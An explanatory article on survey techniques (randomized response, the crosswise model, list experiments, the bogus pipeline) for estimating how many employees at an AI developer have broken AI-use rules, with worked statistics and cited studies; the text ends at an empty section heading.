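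In Kuk's 1990 design, respondents answer "red" or "black" instead of "yes" or "no". They draw a card from each of two packs and report the colour of the first if they have used AI in a prohibited way and of the second if they haven't. If seven-eighths of the first pack and one-eighth of the second are red, the arithmetic is the same as with three coins.

### A harmless question as cover

Another way to spare innocent people a false confession is to give them a true answer to some other question. Walt Simmons suggested this, and Greenberg and colleagues (1969), in *The Unrelated Question Randomized Response Model*, worked out the theory. With probability p the respondent answers the sensitive question, and otherwise a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. The researcher hears a yes or a no without knowing which question it answers. If a share h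 of people would say yes to the harmless question,

yes rate = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × h

prevalence = (yes rate − (1 − p) × h)/p

With p = 3/4 and h = 1/2, the harmless question produces a yes from 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of respondents, the same share as three heads did. The yes rate is again 20% and the standard error is again 2.7 points. The two designs are statistically equivalent, though respondents may feel differently about them.

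The researcher has to assume that respondents truthfully answer whichever question chance assigns and that h is correct. If nobody knows h, the researcher can use Greenberg and colleagues' method, which splits the sample in two and uses a different p in each half. The two yes rates are enough to calculate the two unknowns, but the standard error is larger.

### The crosswise model

The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang introduced in 2008, needs no coins or dice. The respondent sees two statements together, for instance:

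- In the past twelve months I ran a model without a required safeguard.
- My mother was born in January, February or March.

They then say only whether their answers to the two are the same (both true or both false) or different (one true, one false). The harmless statement is true for about a quarter of people. With h as that share,

same rate = h × prevalence + (1 − h) × (1 − prevalence)

prevalence = (same rate + h − 1)/(2h − 1)

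In the example, 10 of the 40 rule-breakers have a mother born in those months and answer "same". So do the 270 innocent people whose mothers were born in other months. In total, 280 of the 400 people, or 70%, answer "same", so the estimated share of rule-breakers is (0.70 + 0.25 − 1)/(−0.5) = 0.10.

These are Warner's formulas with "same" in place of "yes" and h in place of p. Jann (2011), in *Plagiarism and cheating on exams*, calls the two models formally identical, and *When to Protect* likewise presents the crosswise model as a version of randomized response that researchers administer differently. It follows that the variance is the same too:

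variance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence)/n + h(1 − h)/(n(2h − 1)²)

Changing h from 1/4 to 3/4 doesn't change the standard error, because h(1 − h) is 3/16 and (2h − 1)² is 1/4 in both cases. A harmless statement with probability 1/4 therefore gives the same standard error, 4.6 points, as Warner's spinner with p = 3/4.

In return, the crosswise model may offer better cooperation. Under forced response, a nervous employee can see that "no" is the answer that looks good. "Same" and "different" don't look like guilt or innocence, and Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, point out that neither lets a respondent explicitly deny the behaviour. "Same" is slightly less suspicious whenever h is below 1/2, but they doubt that many people would work this out during a survey. They asked German students whether they had crossed the road against a red signal in front of children,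 and told some of them to answer in a way that made a good impression. The instruction sharply lowered the estimate from a direct question but did not affect the crosswise estimate. That fits their explanation, though it doesn't show that the crosswise answers were true.

The researcher assumes that respondents compare their two answers correctly, since careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%. The harmless fact also has to be unrelated to the sensitive one and unknown to anyone who sees the answers. This last requirement matters when surveying employees, because many crosswise surveys use the respondent's own birthday, which is in every personnel file. If the company knows that an engineer was born in July and the statement says January to March, answering "different" reveals that the engineer has used AI in a prohibited way. A mother's birthday is safer, but it isn't always secret.

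*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) describes a better way to randomise, which four surveys of elite athletes about doping used. The athlete sees five two-digit numbers and silently memorises one. A second set of five numbers then appears, containing exactly one number from the first set, so the statement "my number is in this set" is true with probability 1/5. The computer can identify the repeated number but not the one the athlete picked.

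In the extended version of the model, a randomly chosen half of the respondents see four of their five numbers again, which makes the probability 4/5. If everyone follows the instructions, "same" should be as common in one half as "different" is in the other. A gap suggests that some people chose whichever answer felt safer. Sayed and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the athletes' answers found such a preference, for the answer that one statement was true and the other false.

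### When the whole staff answers

So far the 400 employees have been a sample from a much larger staff. Suppose instead that they are the entire staff of the developer, or of the relevant division, and that they all answer. If they answered a direct question honestly, the survey would find exactly 40 rule-breakers, with no sampling error.

With forced response, the coin results still vary. Each rule-breaker says yes with probability 7/8 and everyone else with probability 1/8, so the variance of one person's answer is 7/8 × 1/8 = 7/64 either way. Over 400 people, the number of yeses has a standard deviation of √(400 × 7/64), or about 6.6. Dividing by 400 × 3/4 gives the estimated prevalence a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for the crosswise model.

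Researchers can normally make up for the precision lost to randomization by recruiting more people. That is impossible when the survey already covers the whole staff, and asking everyone again would weaken their protection. Estimates for small teams are even less precise. In a safety team of thirty where everyone answered, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points for forced response and 16 for the crosswise model.

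### How much one answer gives away

It may look as if forced response is simply the better design, with a standard error of 2.7 points against 4.6. But it also protects people less. To measure how much less, computer scientists use local differential privacy, a limit on how much more likely any answer can be from one kind of respondent than from another. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, give the definition for a yes-or-no secret. For every possible answer,

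probability of the answer if the person did it ≤ e^ε × probability of the answer if they did not

and the same has to hold with the two kinds of people swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller one means more protection. The factor e^ε is easier to interpret. *An introduction to local differential privacy protocols using block designs* (2026) calls it the differential privacy ratio, and it is the most by which one answer can multiply or divide an observer's odds that the person did it.

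With three coins, a rule-breaker answers yes with probability 7/8 and anyone else with probability 1/8, so a yes multiplies the odds that the person broke the rule by 7. If an observer initially believes that 10% of staff broke the rule, the odds for any one person rise from 1 to 9 before a yes to 7 to 9 after it, a probability of 44%. This matches the head count, in which 35 of the 80 yeses come from rule-breakers. In the crosswise model, a rule-breaker answers "different" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, so that answer multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability from 10% to only 25%.

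| Design | Standard error, sample of 400 | Standard error, all 400 staff | Most that one answer can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 1.5 points | 0 | No limit |
| Forced response, p = 3/4, q = 1/8 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points | 7 |
| Unrelated question, p = 3/4, h = 1/2 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points | 7 |
| Warner's spinner, p = 3/4 | 4.6 points | 4.3 points | 3 |
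| Crosswise model, h = 1/4 | 4.6 points | 4.3 points | 3 |

The designs perform differently here only because their settings differ. A spinner with p = 7/8 would match the three coins exactly, with a factor of 7 and a standard error of 2.7 points. Forced response with p = 1/2 and q = 1/4 would match the crosswise model. When a design treats yes and no symmetrically, as all of these do, randomization adds R/((R − 1)²n) to the variance, where R is the factor. Han and Hashimoto note that the symmetrical design has the smallest variance of any yes-or-no scheme with the same privacy budget. No other yes-or-no design can therefore get below 2.7 points at a factor of 7, and the choice between designs should depend on which one staff will understand and trust.

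Karmakar and Ghosh report that researchers usually keep ε between 0.001 and 1 when estimating averages or frequencies. An ε of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. Forced response with three coins, at 1.95, and the crosswise example, at 1.10, are both above that range. Karmakar and Ghosh also examine a forced-response survey about tax returns, in which the probability was 1/12 for a forced no and 2/12 for a forced yes. They calculate an ε of 2.30, which they consider high. This corresponds to a factor of 10, because a no is ten times as likely from an honest taxpayer as from a cheat. A yes is only 5.5 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer. An employee who is afraid of dismissal worries about what a yes would reveal, so the formal measure can exaggerate the danger as they see it.

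In a popular classroom version, respondents toss a coin, say yes on heads and tell the truth on tails. A yes doubles the odds that a respondent broke the rule, but a no changes the odds by an infinite factor. Rule-breakers who follow the instructions always say yes, so a no proves innocence if everyone follows them. This means that anyone who wants to clear their name can ignore the coin and say no. A design that also tells some respondents at random to say no removes this proof, because some rule-breakers will then say no as instructed.

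Han and Hashimoto use the idea to measure AI use without asking anyone. They put a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, into text written by a language model. The watermark is too weak to show reliably whether a single text came from the model, but it can be used to estimate the share of model-written texts in a large collection. With 100 essays and an ε of 2, the estimate was typically off by about 11 percentage points. This method avoids dishonest answers, but it measures use of a watermarked model, whether or not that use was prohibited.

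### Asking more than once

Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the researcher asks the same person twice, with new coin flips each time, the factors multiply and the limit rises from 7 to 49. Two yeses would move the odds from 1:9 to 49:9, a probability of 84%. With the crosswise model, the limit would be 9 and the probability 50%.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) finds that privacy erodes in the same way in a scheme that responds to a stream of reports but sometimes ignores them and responds at random. The paper defines privacy as a limit on how much a change in the reports could alter the probability of any outcome. If nine responses in ten are random, the limit is 10 percentage points after one round and 65 after ten.

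Privacy loss also adds up across questions about different breaches, although less directly. An answer about an unapproved coding tool reveals little about skipped safety reviews if the two are unrelated, but if the same people tend to do both, each answer is also evidence about the other breach. Setting one limit for the whole questionnaire is the cautious choice. Keeping the total factor at 7 over five questions allows a factor of only about 1.5 for each, which raises the standard error for each question from 2.7 points to almost 13.

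It would be a mistake to avoid this by reusing the same source of chance. Suppose a crosswise survey pairs two sensitive questions with the same question about the respondent's mother's birthday, and a respondent answers "same" to one pair and "different" to the other. Exactly one of the two sensitive answers must then be yes, so the researcher knows that this person broke one of the two rules, but not which one.

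Randomization also makes the links between behaviours look weaker than they are. Ruiz (2026), in *Differential privacy with adjustable preservation of multivariate relationships*, derives an exact formula for how much it shrinks the covariance, a measure of how strongly two behaviours are associated. Each question multiplies the covariance by its own factor. For two questions with three coins each, it falls to 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, of its true size, and for two crosswise questions it falls to a quarter. A researcher can correct for this, but needs many more respondents to tell whether the people who skip reviews are the same ones who use forbidden tools.

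### When the loss is worth it

Randomizing makes sense when it prevents more error from lying than it adds through noise. Warner compared the two using the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the example, if everyone is honest under forced response, it has a lower error than the direct question once more than about 23% of rule-breakers deny what they did when asked directly. For the crosswise model, the threshold is about 44%. Both thresholds are far below the 85% of tax-evading firms in Uganda that denied evading tax.

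The lying rates at which forced response becomes more accurate than a direct question also fall as the survey grows, because adding respondents reduces the noise but not the bias from lying. With 4,000 employees, the rate would be about 7% of rule-breakers, but a developer with 400 staff can't survey that many people.

However, randomized response assumes that people will answer honestly, which is a large assumption. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) checked answers against actual cheating in dice games and found that forced-response and unrelated-question designs did not reduce misreporting. If people lie just as much with randomization as without it, the added noise brings the researcher no benefit.

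### Dutch researchers and misconduct

*Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the technique in the half-century after Warner's article. One of the largest since then is the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, reported in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022). It asked academics whether they had fabricated (made up) or falsified (manipulated) data or results in the previous three years. This comes close to the situation at an AI developer, because the survey asked researchers about conduct that could end their careers.

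The survey invited researchers from 15 universities and 7 university medical centres. According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity*, the target was about 40,000 people. An outside company, Kantar Public, sent 63,778 emails and collected the answers without storing internet addresses, and the research team never handled respondents' email addresses. Gopalakrishna and colleagues used randomized response only for the two misconduct questions because it takes longer, and using it throughout would have made the survey too long. They asked about 11 lesser practices, such as leaving out a study's flaws, on an ordinary scale from never to always.

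Among the 6,813 people who finished the questionnaire, the estimated rates were 4.3% for fabrication (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 5.7%), 4.2% for falsification (2.8% to 5.6%), and 8.3% for at least one of the two (6.2% to 10.3%). These point estimates imply that only about 0.2% had done both. That would be surprising if people who do one tend to do the other, but the intervals allow for much more overlap.

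Protecting respondents' privacy widened the survey's intervals. The interval for fabrication implies a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, whereas asking 6,813 people directly would have given about 0.25 if they had answered honestly. The survey was therefore about as precise as roughly 800 honest direct answers. Estimates for smaller groups were very imprecise. The estimate of fabrication in the arts and humanities was 0.7%, with an interval from 0 to 5.1%.

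The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions that supported the survey, the only ones where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate it reliably. Randomization can't correct for people who never open the questionnaire. If the same share of the 400 employees answered, there would be about 85 responses, and the standard error for forced response would rise from 2.7 percentage points to about 5.8.

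Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that their misconduct figures may be more valid than earlier ones because they used randomized response. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* pooled earlier surveys that asked directly, and found that 1.97% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, with an interval from 0.86% to 4.45%. The comparable Dutch figure is 8.3% for either kind of misconduct, and its whole interval lies above the earlier one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the earlier surveys used different wording and asked different scientists, and those differences alone could explain it. A fairer test would have asked a random part of the Dutch sample directly. Every respondent got the randomized version, so the survey can't show whether it made anyone more honest.

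## How does the item count technique work?

The item count technique hides individual answers without using coins, dice or birthdays. Respondents read a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. A random half of the sample gets a list of harmless statements, and the other half gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation. Political scientists usually call it a list experiment. According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), they now prefer it to every other way of asking sensitive questions.

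### A list for an AI developer

Take the same 400 employees as before, 10% of whom have broken the rule. The researcher picks 200 of them at random and shows them this short list:

- I drink coffee or tea while I work.
- I listen to music while I work.
- I keep a handwritten to-do list.
- I do my most focused work before nine in the morning.

The other 200 see a long list, which has the same four statements and one more:

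- In the past twelve months I put confidential data into an AI tool that the company had not approved.

Both groups answer one question: how many of these statements are true of you? Suppose the four habits are true of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the staff. The average count on the short list is then 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0. On the long list it is 2.1, because one person in ten adds one to their count. Chance decided who saw which list, so the two halves should drink about as much coffee as each other, and only the fifth statement can explain a lasting difference:

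prevalence = mean count on the long list − mean count on the short list

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes a well-known American study from the 1990s that worked in the same way. White Southerners said how many things on a list upset them, and the long list added a black family moving in next door. The average count was 2.37 for the long list and 1.95 for the short one, so the added item upset an estimated 42% of them.

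An employee who answers "three" does not reveal whether they have used AI in prohibited ways. The technique is also simpler for respondents than most randomized response designs because they only have to count. Those who have followed the rules never have to give an answer that sounds like a confession.

The researcher must assume two things. The first is that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others. It could, if an engineer who sees the statement about confidential data becomes suspicious of the survey and answers less openly even about the to-do list. The second is that people report their true count, including the sensitive statement if it applies to them. If every rule-breaker leaves it out, the two averages will match and the estimate will be zero.

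Researchers can partly test the first assumption. Adding a statement to the list can't lower an honest count, so if noticeably more people report a count of two or less on the long list than on the short one, something has gone wrong. Blair and colleagues had enough information to run a test of this kind on 166 list experiments, and 160 passed, but they point out that researchers may never have published the experiments that failed. The test also can't detect rule-breakers who leave the extra statement out of their count, because their counts look like those of innocent people.

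### When the count gives the answer away

The protection fails completely at both ends of the scale. An employee who reports five on the long list has said yes to every item, including the prohibited use, and one who reports zero has denied them all. The counts in between also give some information about whether the employee said yes to the prohibited use. The table assumes that the four habits are unrelated to each other and to rule-breaking.

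| Count on the long list | Chance of this count if the person did it | Chance if they did not | Effect on the odds that they did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.8% | Falls to zero |
| 1 | 3.8% | 24.6% | Divided by 6.4 |
| 2 | 24.6% | 43.0% | Divided by 1.7 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 24.6% | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| 4 | 24.6% | 3.8% | Multiplied by 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0% | Certain |

A count of three barely changes the probability that the person broke the rule. A count of four raises it from 10% to 42%, almost as much as a yes did with three coins. Forced response with three coins never multiplied the odds by more than 7, but the item count technique has no upper limit, because an honest count of five reveals that the person broke the rule. About 20 of the 200 people with the long list are rule-breakers, and the chance that at least one of them has an honest count of five is slightly better than even.

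That person will probably notice the problem and say "four". With a well-made list, the estimate would fall only from 10% to 9.6% even if everyone in this position did so. It would fall much further if most people shared all the harmless habits. The usual precaution is to include one statement that is true of nearly everybody and one that is true of hardly anybody.

An employer may know the answers to the harmless items, as with birthdays in the crosswise model. If the list asked about working from home, flying to a conference and booking a standing desk, the company could look up those answers, subtract them from the count and work out the answer to the sensitive item. Items about coffee and to-do lists are better, since few companies keep records of them.

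Even a perfect list hides a respondent's answer only from other people. Blair and colleagues note that respondents still know what they are counting, so the method can't help with someone who would rather not admit to themselves that they broke the rules.

### Nine points of noise

The method's greatest weakness is its imprecision. In the example, the harmless count has a standard deviation of about 0.9, and so a variance of 0.81. This is typical: the average variance in the experiments that Blair and colleagues collected was 0.75. If prohibited use is unrelated to the habits, the fifth statement adds 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which makes the variance on the long list 0.90. The standard error of the difference is

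√(0.81/200 + 0.90/200) = 0.092

or 9.2 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such surveys would give an estimate between −8% and 28%. To bring the standard error down to 2.5 points, the researcher would need about 5,500 respondents.

For comparison, the standard error was 1.5 points for a direct question answered honestly, 2.7 for forced response and 4.6 for the crosswise model. The list is much less precise because half the respondents never see the sensitive statement, and the other half's counts also vary with unrelated habits involving coffee and music. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question when half the population has done the sensitive thing. At 10% prevalence the ratio is nearer 38, because the variance of a direct question shrinks as the behaviour gets rarer and the variance from the harmless habits does not.

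Surveying the entire staff hardly reduces the standard error. If the 400 people were the entire staff, it would still be 9.1 points, because which half saw which list would still be random. For a safety team of thirty, it would be about 34 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

A survey in Kenya after the 2007 election illustrates this noise. One group's long list included receiving money from a party or politician, and another's included voting for someone because of such money. From the counts that Blair and colleagues reprint, the list estimates are about 20% for receiving money and 23% for being swayed by it, each with a standard error of about 5 points. Taken literally, more people were swayed by money than received it, but the difference is well within chance. Direct questions gave about the same figure as the list for receiving money, but a much lower one for being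 swayed by it. Staff at an AI developer might similarly admit to having a forbidden tool but conceal what they did with it.

Noise this large is worth accepting only if lying is very common. Warner weighed bias against noise using the mean squared error. By that measure, a list answered honestly by 400 employees is better than a direct question only if more than about 92% of rule-breakers would deny breaking the rule when asked directly. The threshold was 23% for forced response and 44% for the crosswise model. In Uganda, 85% of tax-evading firms denied evading tax, and even that rate would be too low to justify a list with only 400 respondents.

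### Better lists

Miller proposed several remedies for this problem, including the double list. The researcher writes two different sets of harmless statements. All staff answer both lists, but half see the sensitive statement on the first list and half see it on the second. Everyone now gives information about the prohibited use, and averaging the two estimates roughly halves the variance. In the example, the standard error falls from 9.2 points to 6.5.

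The standard error falls further if people who agree with many harmless statements on one list tend to agree with many on the other. The researcher can then use each person's count on the purely harmless list to predict the harmless part of their other count, and so subtract some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two harmless counts, the standard error would be about 4.7 points.

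Within a single list, by contrast, the researcher wants statements that rarely apply to the same person. Suppose a statement about doing one's best work after nine at night replaces the one about to-do lists. Hardly anyone does their best work both then and before nine in the morning, so fewer people reach a very high count, and the number of harmless statements that apply varies less from person to person. Blair and colleagues estimate that choosing statements well reduces the variance by 40% to 55%. Here that would give a standard error between 6.2 and 7.2 points. If the double list then halved the remaining variance, the standard error would be between 4.4 and 5.1 points, about the same as for the crosswise model.

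The harmless count still has to vary between respondents. If it were always exactly two, the habits would add no noise, but a total of three would reveal that the respondent had counted the sensitive statement. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend three to five statements that are neutral and similar in context to the sensitive one, with a practice example first.

Another remedy combines the list with a direct question. The researcher counts everyone who admits the behaviour when asked directly and uses the list only to estimate how many of the rest are hiding it. In the applications that Blair and colleagues cite, this cut the variance of the estimate by 12% to 50%. The method assumes that nobody falsely admits the behaviour. It reduces the variance most when many people admit it, and frightened employees may not.

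In a variant called the person count technique, respondents think of, say, three people they know and report how many have done something. A random half include themselves in the total. *A New Version of the Item Count Technique for Asking Sensitive Questions* (Wolter, 2019) tested this on hostility to refugees. The estimates were higher than those from direct questions for all four statements, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. For a rare breach, the technique could be more precise than an ordinary list because most respondents' acquaintances would add nothing to the count. With three acquaintances who each have a 10% chance of having done it, the standard error for 400 employees would be about 5.6 percentage points. But employees may dislike counting their colleagues' breaches even more than their own.

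A third version, the item sum technique, asks for a total amount instead of a number of true statements. A developer could use it to estimate how many hours staff spent on a forbidden tool by asking for the total hours they spent on that tool and something harmless.

### Students who cheated with AI

Researchers have already used the technique to estimate forbidden AI use, mainly among students. Nguyen and Goto surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. All three groups saw four harmless statements, such as planning to attend a summer course. One group also saw a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and another saw a statement about intending to do so. The group that saw only the harmless statements was then asked directly about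 both having cheated and intending to cheat with ChatGPT.

When asked directly, 9.6% of students said they had cheated, while the list estimate was 23.7%. For the intention to cheat, the two methods gave similar results, at 22.5% and 21.6%. More than twice as many students openly said they planned to cheat as admitted having cheated. This makes some sense, because the university punishes cheating but not plans to cheat. Students fail the subject for a first offence and can be expelled for a repeat offence. The schools that impose these penalties also sent the survey invitations through their internal systems, much as an AI developer might.

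Precision falls quickly as groups get smaller. Nguyen and Goto report that about 33% of female students in the later years had cheated, 43 percentage points more than among newer female students. The estimate for the newer students must therefore have been about −10%, which is impossible for a share of students. Nguyen and Goto reasonably describe this as no proof of cheating in that group, but their conclusion that women cheat more as they advance depends on the same estimate.

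Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted this design for British undergraduates in their second year or above, recruited in August 2024 through the survey platform Prolific. In the list experiment, 616 students received a short list of six harmless statements and 640 received a long list of seven statements. As in Vietnam, the students with the short list then answered a direct question. Newton also merged the lowest and highest answer options on the long list into one, "0 or 7". A student for whom all seven statements were true could choose this option without confessing, because most people who chose it would have a count of zero.

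This protection can slightly lower the estimate. Newton counted every "0 or 7" as a zero because 34 people with the short list had answered zero and only one had answered six. Each student whose true count was seven would lower the estimate by 7/640, or 1.1 percentage points. Newton also opened the two versions of the survey in turn, in batches of about 100 people, so the assignment wasn't strictly random.

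The estimated rate of cheating with AI in the previous twelve months was 21.9% from the list and 8.9% from the direct question. The table's ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors and sample sizes.

| Study and behaviour | Direct question | List | List minus direct, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, has cheated | 9.6% (7 to 12) | 23.7% (10 to 37) | 14.0 (0 to 28) |
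| Nguyen and Goto, intends to cheat | 22.5% (19 to 26) | 21.6% (8 to 35) | −0.9 (−15 to 13) |
| Newton, cheated in the past year | 8.9% (7 to 11) | 21.9% (9 to 35) | 13.1 (0 to 26) |

The two list estimates of actual cheating are very close, but their intervals are so wide that this is partly luck. The interval for each gap between the methods only just excludes zero. Pooled, the two gaps come to about 13.5 points, with an interval from 4 to 23, so chance alone is unlikely to explain both.

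Students' uncertainty about what counts as cheating may also explain part of the gap. Neither study defined cheating for them. In Newton's direct question, students could answer yes, no, or "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", and 9.4% chose the last option. The list had no such option, so unsure students had to decide whether to count the statement. If all of them had counted it, the figure would have risen from 8.9% to 18.3% without anyone hiding anything, leaving only a few points of the gap unexplained.

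The students disagreed about what counted as cheating. One, who is dyslexic, had used AI to turn research notes into a first draft and called it cheating. Another had asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and said this was not cheating. Yet 85% of the students agreed that they knew their university's rules. Newton's 22% is therefore an estimate of the share of students who thought they had cheated, which may be well above or below the share who broke a rule. This is another reason to ask about a specific act, as the example list does.

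In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a double list on people who answer surveys for money. On 28 July 2026 they recruited 2,500 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through Prolific. They randomly assigned 504 to answer directly whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a study on the platform, and the other 1,996 to answer through two lists. If the counts of harmless items have typical variance, a double list of that size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, less than half of Newton's. The statement about AI use names an act, which avoids the trouble with "cheating". But Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that it covers AI help of any kind, including help that the study's instructions allowed, so it doesn't measure rule-breaking either.

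### Three decades of lists and direct questions

Because individual list experiments are noisy, it helps to look at many together. Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted through 2017, published or not. In 264 cases where the researchers had expected people to misreport, they compared the list's results with those of a direct question.

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several figures in the original article, reports that lists gave estimates 3.5 points higher on average than direct questions for the 196 things that researchers expected people to hide. The gap varied widely by topic. It was 8.4 points for vote buying and close to zero for racial and religious prejudice, which surprised Blair and colleagues. For the 68 things that researchers expected people to exaggerate, such as support for an authoritarian government, direct questions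 gave figures about 12 points higher than lists.

*Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann, 2021) analysed 303 comparisons from 89 articles. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, 2019), an earlier presentation of the work, reports an average difference of 8.5 points in the expected direction. One reason this exceeds the 3.5-point average is probably that it combines behaviour people hide with behaviour people exaggerate. Prohibited AI use is mostly behaviour people hide, so 3.5 points is the better guide, although the difference for vote buying, which is also against the rules, was closer to 8.5.

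Neither average is a good predictor of the next survey's result. Junkermann and colleagues calculate that 95% of future differences should fall between −11 and +28 points. Blair and colleagues give a range from −19 to +26 for behaviour people are expected to hide. A developer that ran a list experiment could easily get a lower figure than from a direct question. Junkermann and colleagues conclude that the technique works but isn't reliable. They also find that double lists seem to do worse than single ones, even though the double list is one of the main remedies for noise.

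Many of the experiments were also too small. Blair and colleagues judge that in 98 of the 264 experiments, a direct question would probably have been more accurate even if everyone had answered the list honestly. They calculate that a list with 1,000 respondents is worth using only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points.

Ehler and colleagues say that all the studies they analysed judge whether a method "works" or is "worse" by the more-is-better assumption, which treats the higher estimate of a disapproved behaviour as the more accurate one. A list can yield a higher estimate because rule-breakers feel safe enough to count the sensitive statement, but also because some people don't read the list. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, so careless respondents affect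 the estimate as if half of them were rule-breakers. If 10% of the 400 employees answered this way and the rest were honest, the estimate would be 14% instead of 10%.

*False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021) suggests that the problem is less severe for lists than for the crosswise model. But comparing two survey methods can't show how severe it is in any given case, because the researchers in these studies didn't know what the respondents had done. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against records of the same individuals, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question.

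## Does the prospect of being checked, or a reward for truth, make people more honest?

Randomized response and list experiments are meant to protect people who answer honestly. The bogus pipeline is meant to discourage lying by convincing respondents that the researchers will find out the truth anyway. The Bayesian truth serum is a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. These last two methods would have an advantage at a developer with only a few hundred staff, because they don't add random noise to the answers.

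### A fake lie detector

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, started from the premise that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine". On that premise, people who believe a machine can read their true feelings should try to be accurate when a researcher asks them to predict its reading.

The machine is fake, so most of the effort goes into convincing participants that it works. In one experiment, a student first answered five harmless questions about films and music, and an accomplice secretly copied her answers. She then sat at a console with a steering wheel that moved a pointer along a scale from −3 to 3. The experimenter attached electrodes to her forearms and told her that they picked up her first impulse to turn the wheel, before she could distort it. As he read out the five questions again, lights flashed and someone in the next room moved a needle to the answers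 she had given earlier. He also invited her to try to fool the machine on one question, and she failed.

The experimenter then covered the meter and asked her to predict its readings on the study's real questions, which were about a man she had just heard being abusive to a stranger on the phone. Women attached to the machine said they disliked him, while women who answered with it switched off said they liked him.

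In another experiment, 60 white male students rated how well various traits described either Americans or black people. The average rating of black people as "honest" was 0.67 on an ordinary form and −0.33 with the machine on. The rating of Americans rose from −0.27 on the form to 0.60 with the machine on, so the machine didn't simply make the students harsher.

Perhaps the machine made people truthful, but Jones and Sigall cautioned that people unsure of their own feelings might also prefer to admit to prejudice, since being found more tolerant than they claimed is less embarrassing than the reverse. Similarly, an engineer who can't remember whether the company had approved a tool might report prohibited use to be safe, which could be a false positive. Jones and Sigall also acknowledged that they didn't know whether simply asking people to be completely candid would have worked as well.

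### How large is the effect?

The main review, *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993), pooled 31 studies and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations in the expected direction, according to Aguinis and Henle's *Empirical Assessment of the Ethics of the Bogus Pipeline*. On a seven-point attitude scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be a shift of 0.6 points. The effect was larger when researchers asked people to guess the machine's output, as Jones and Sigall had.

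Roese and Jamieson conclude that the method probably makes answers more truthful, but they describe the earlier evidence for its validity as indirect. Much of the research concerned attitudes, which can't be checked against records. The usual evidence is that people answer differently with the machine than without it, so the conclusion depends on a version of the more-is-better assumption.

The effect may be smaller for behaviour. Aguinis and Henle report that a separate meta-analysis of studies on smoking found an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations, though the effect was larger when the procedure was more credible. If 20% of people admit to smoking on an ordinary questionnaire, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations would raise the figure to about 25%.

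In a later experiment, the researchers could check each answer and didn't have to lie. Hanmer, Banks and White, in *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting*, surveyed 2,517 Americans online just after the November 2010 elections. One group got a standard question about whether they had voted. Another group first read that public records show who voted and that the researchers would compare those records with the survey answers. A third group read only that some people who say they voted turn out not to have. The researchers then obtained the respondents' voting records.

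Of the non-voters, 24.8% falsely claimed to have voted when asked the standard question, compared with 17.2% of those who read about the check. The milder hint reduced this to about 20%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hanmer and colleagues explain the effect much as Jones and Sigall would. Being caught lying about having voted looks worse than admitting to not voting.

The experiment also showed no sign that the warning led people to confess falsely to not voting. In the whole sample, 14.5% of answers to the standard question disagreed with the records. False claims of voting made up 11.8 points of this, leaving 2.7% of respondents who apparently voted but said they hadn't. With the warning, the figure was 2.4%. The warning doesn't seem to have made many people quit the survey, since only three of those who received it dropped out.

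Still, more than two-thirds of the false claims remained after an explicit and truthful warning. If a warning worked equally well on the hundred imaginary employees, the number who denied their prohibited use would fall from 12 to about 8, and the survey's estimate would rise from 12% to 16%, compared with a true figure of 20%. Even that may be optimistic, because non-voters risked only embarrassment, while an employee who fears dismissal could lose the job either by admitting a breach or by being caught in a lie.

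### Why checking and hiding don't mix

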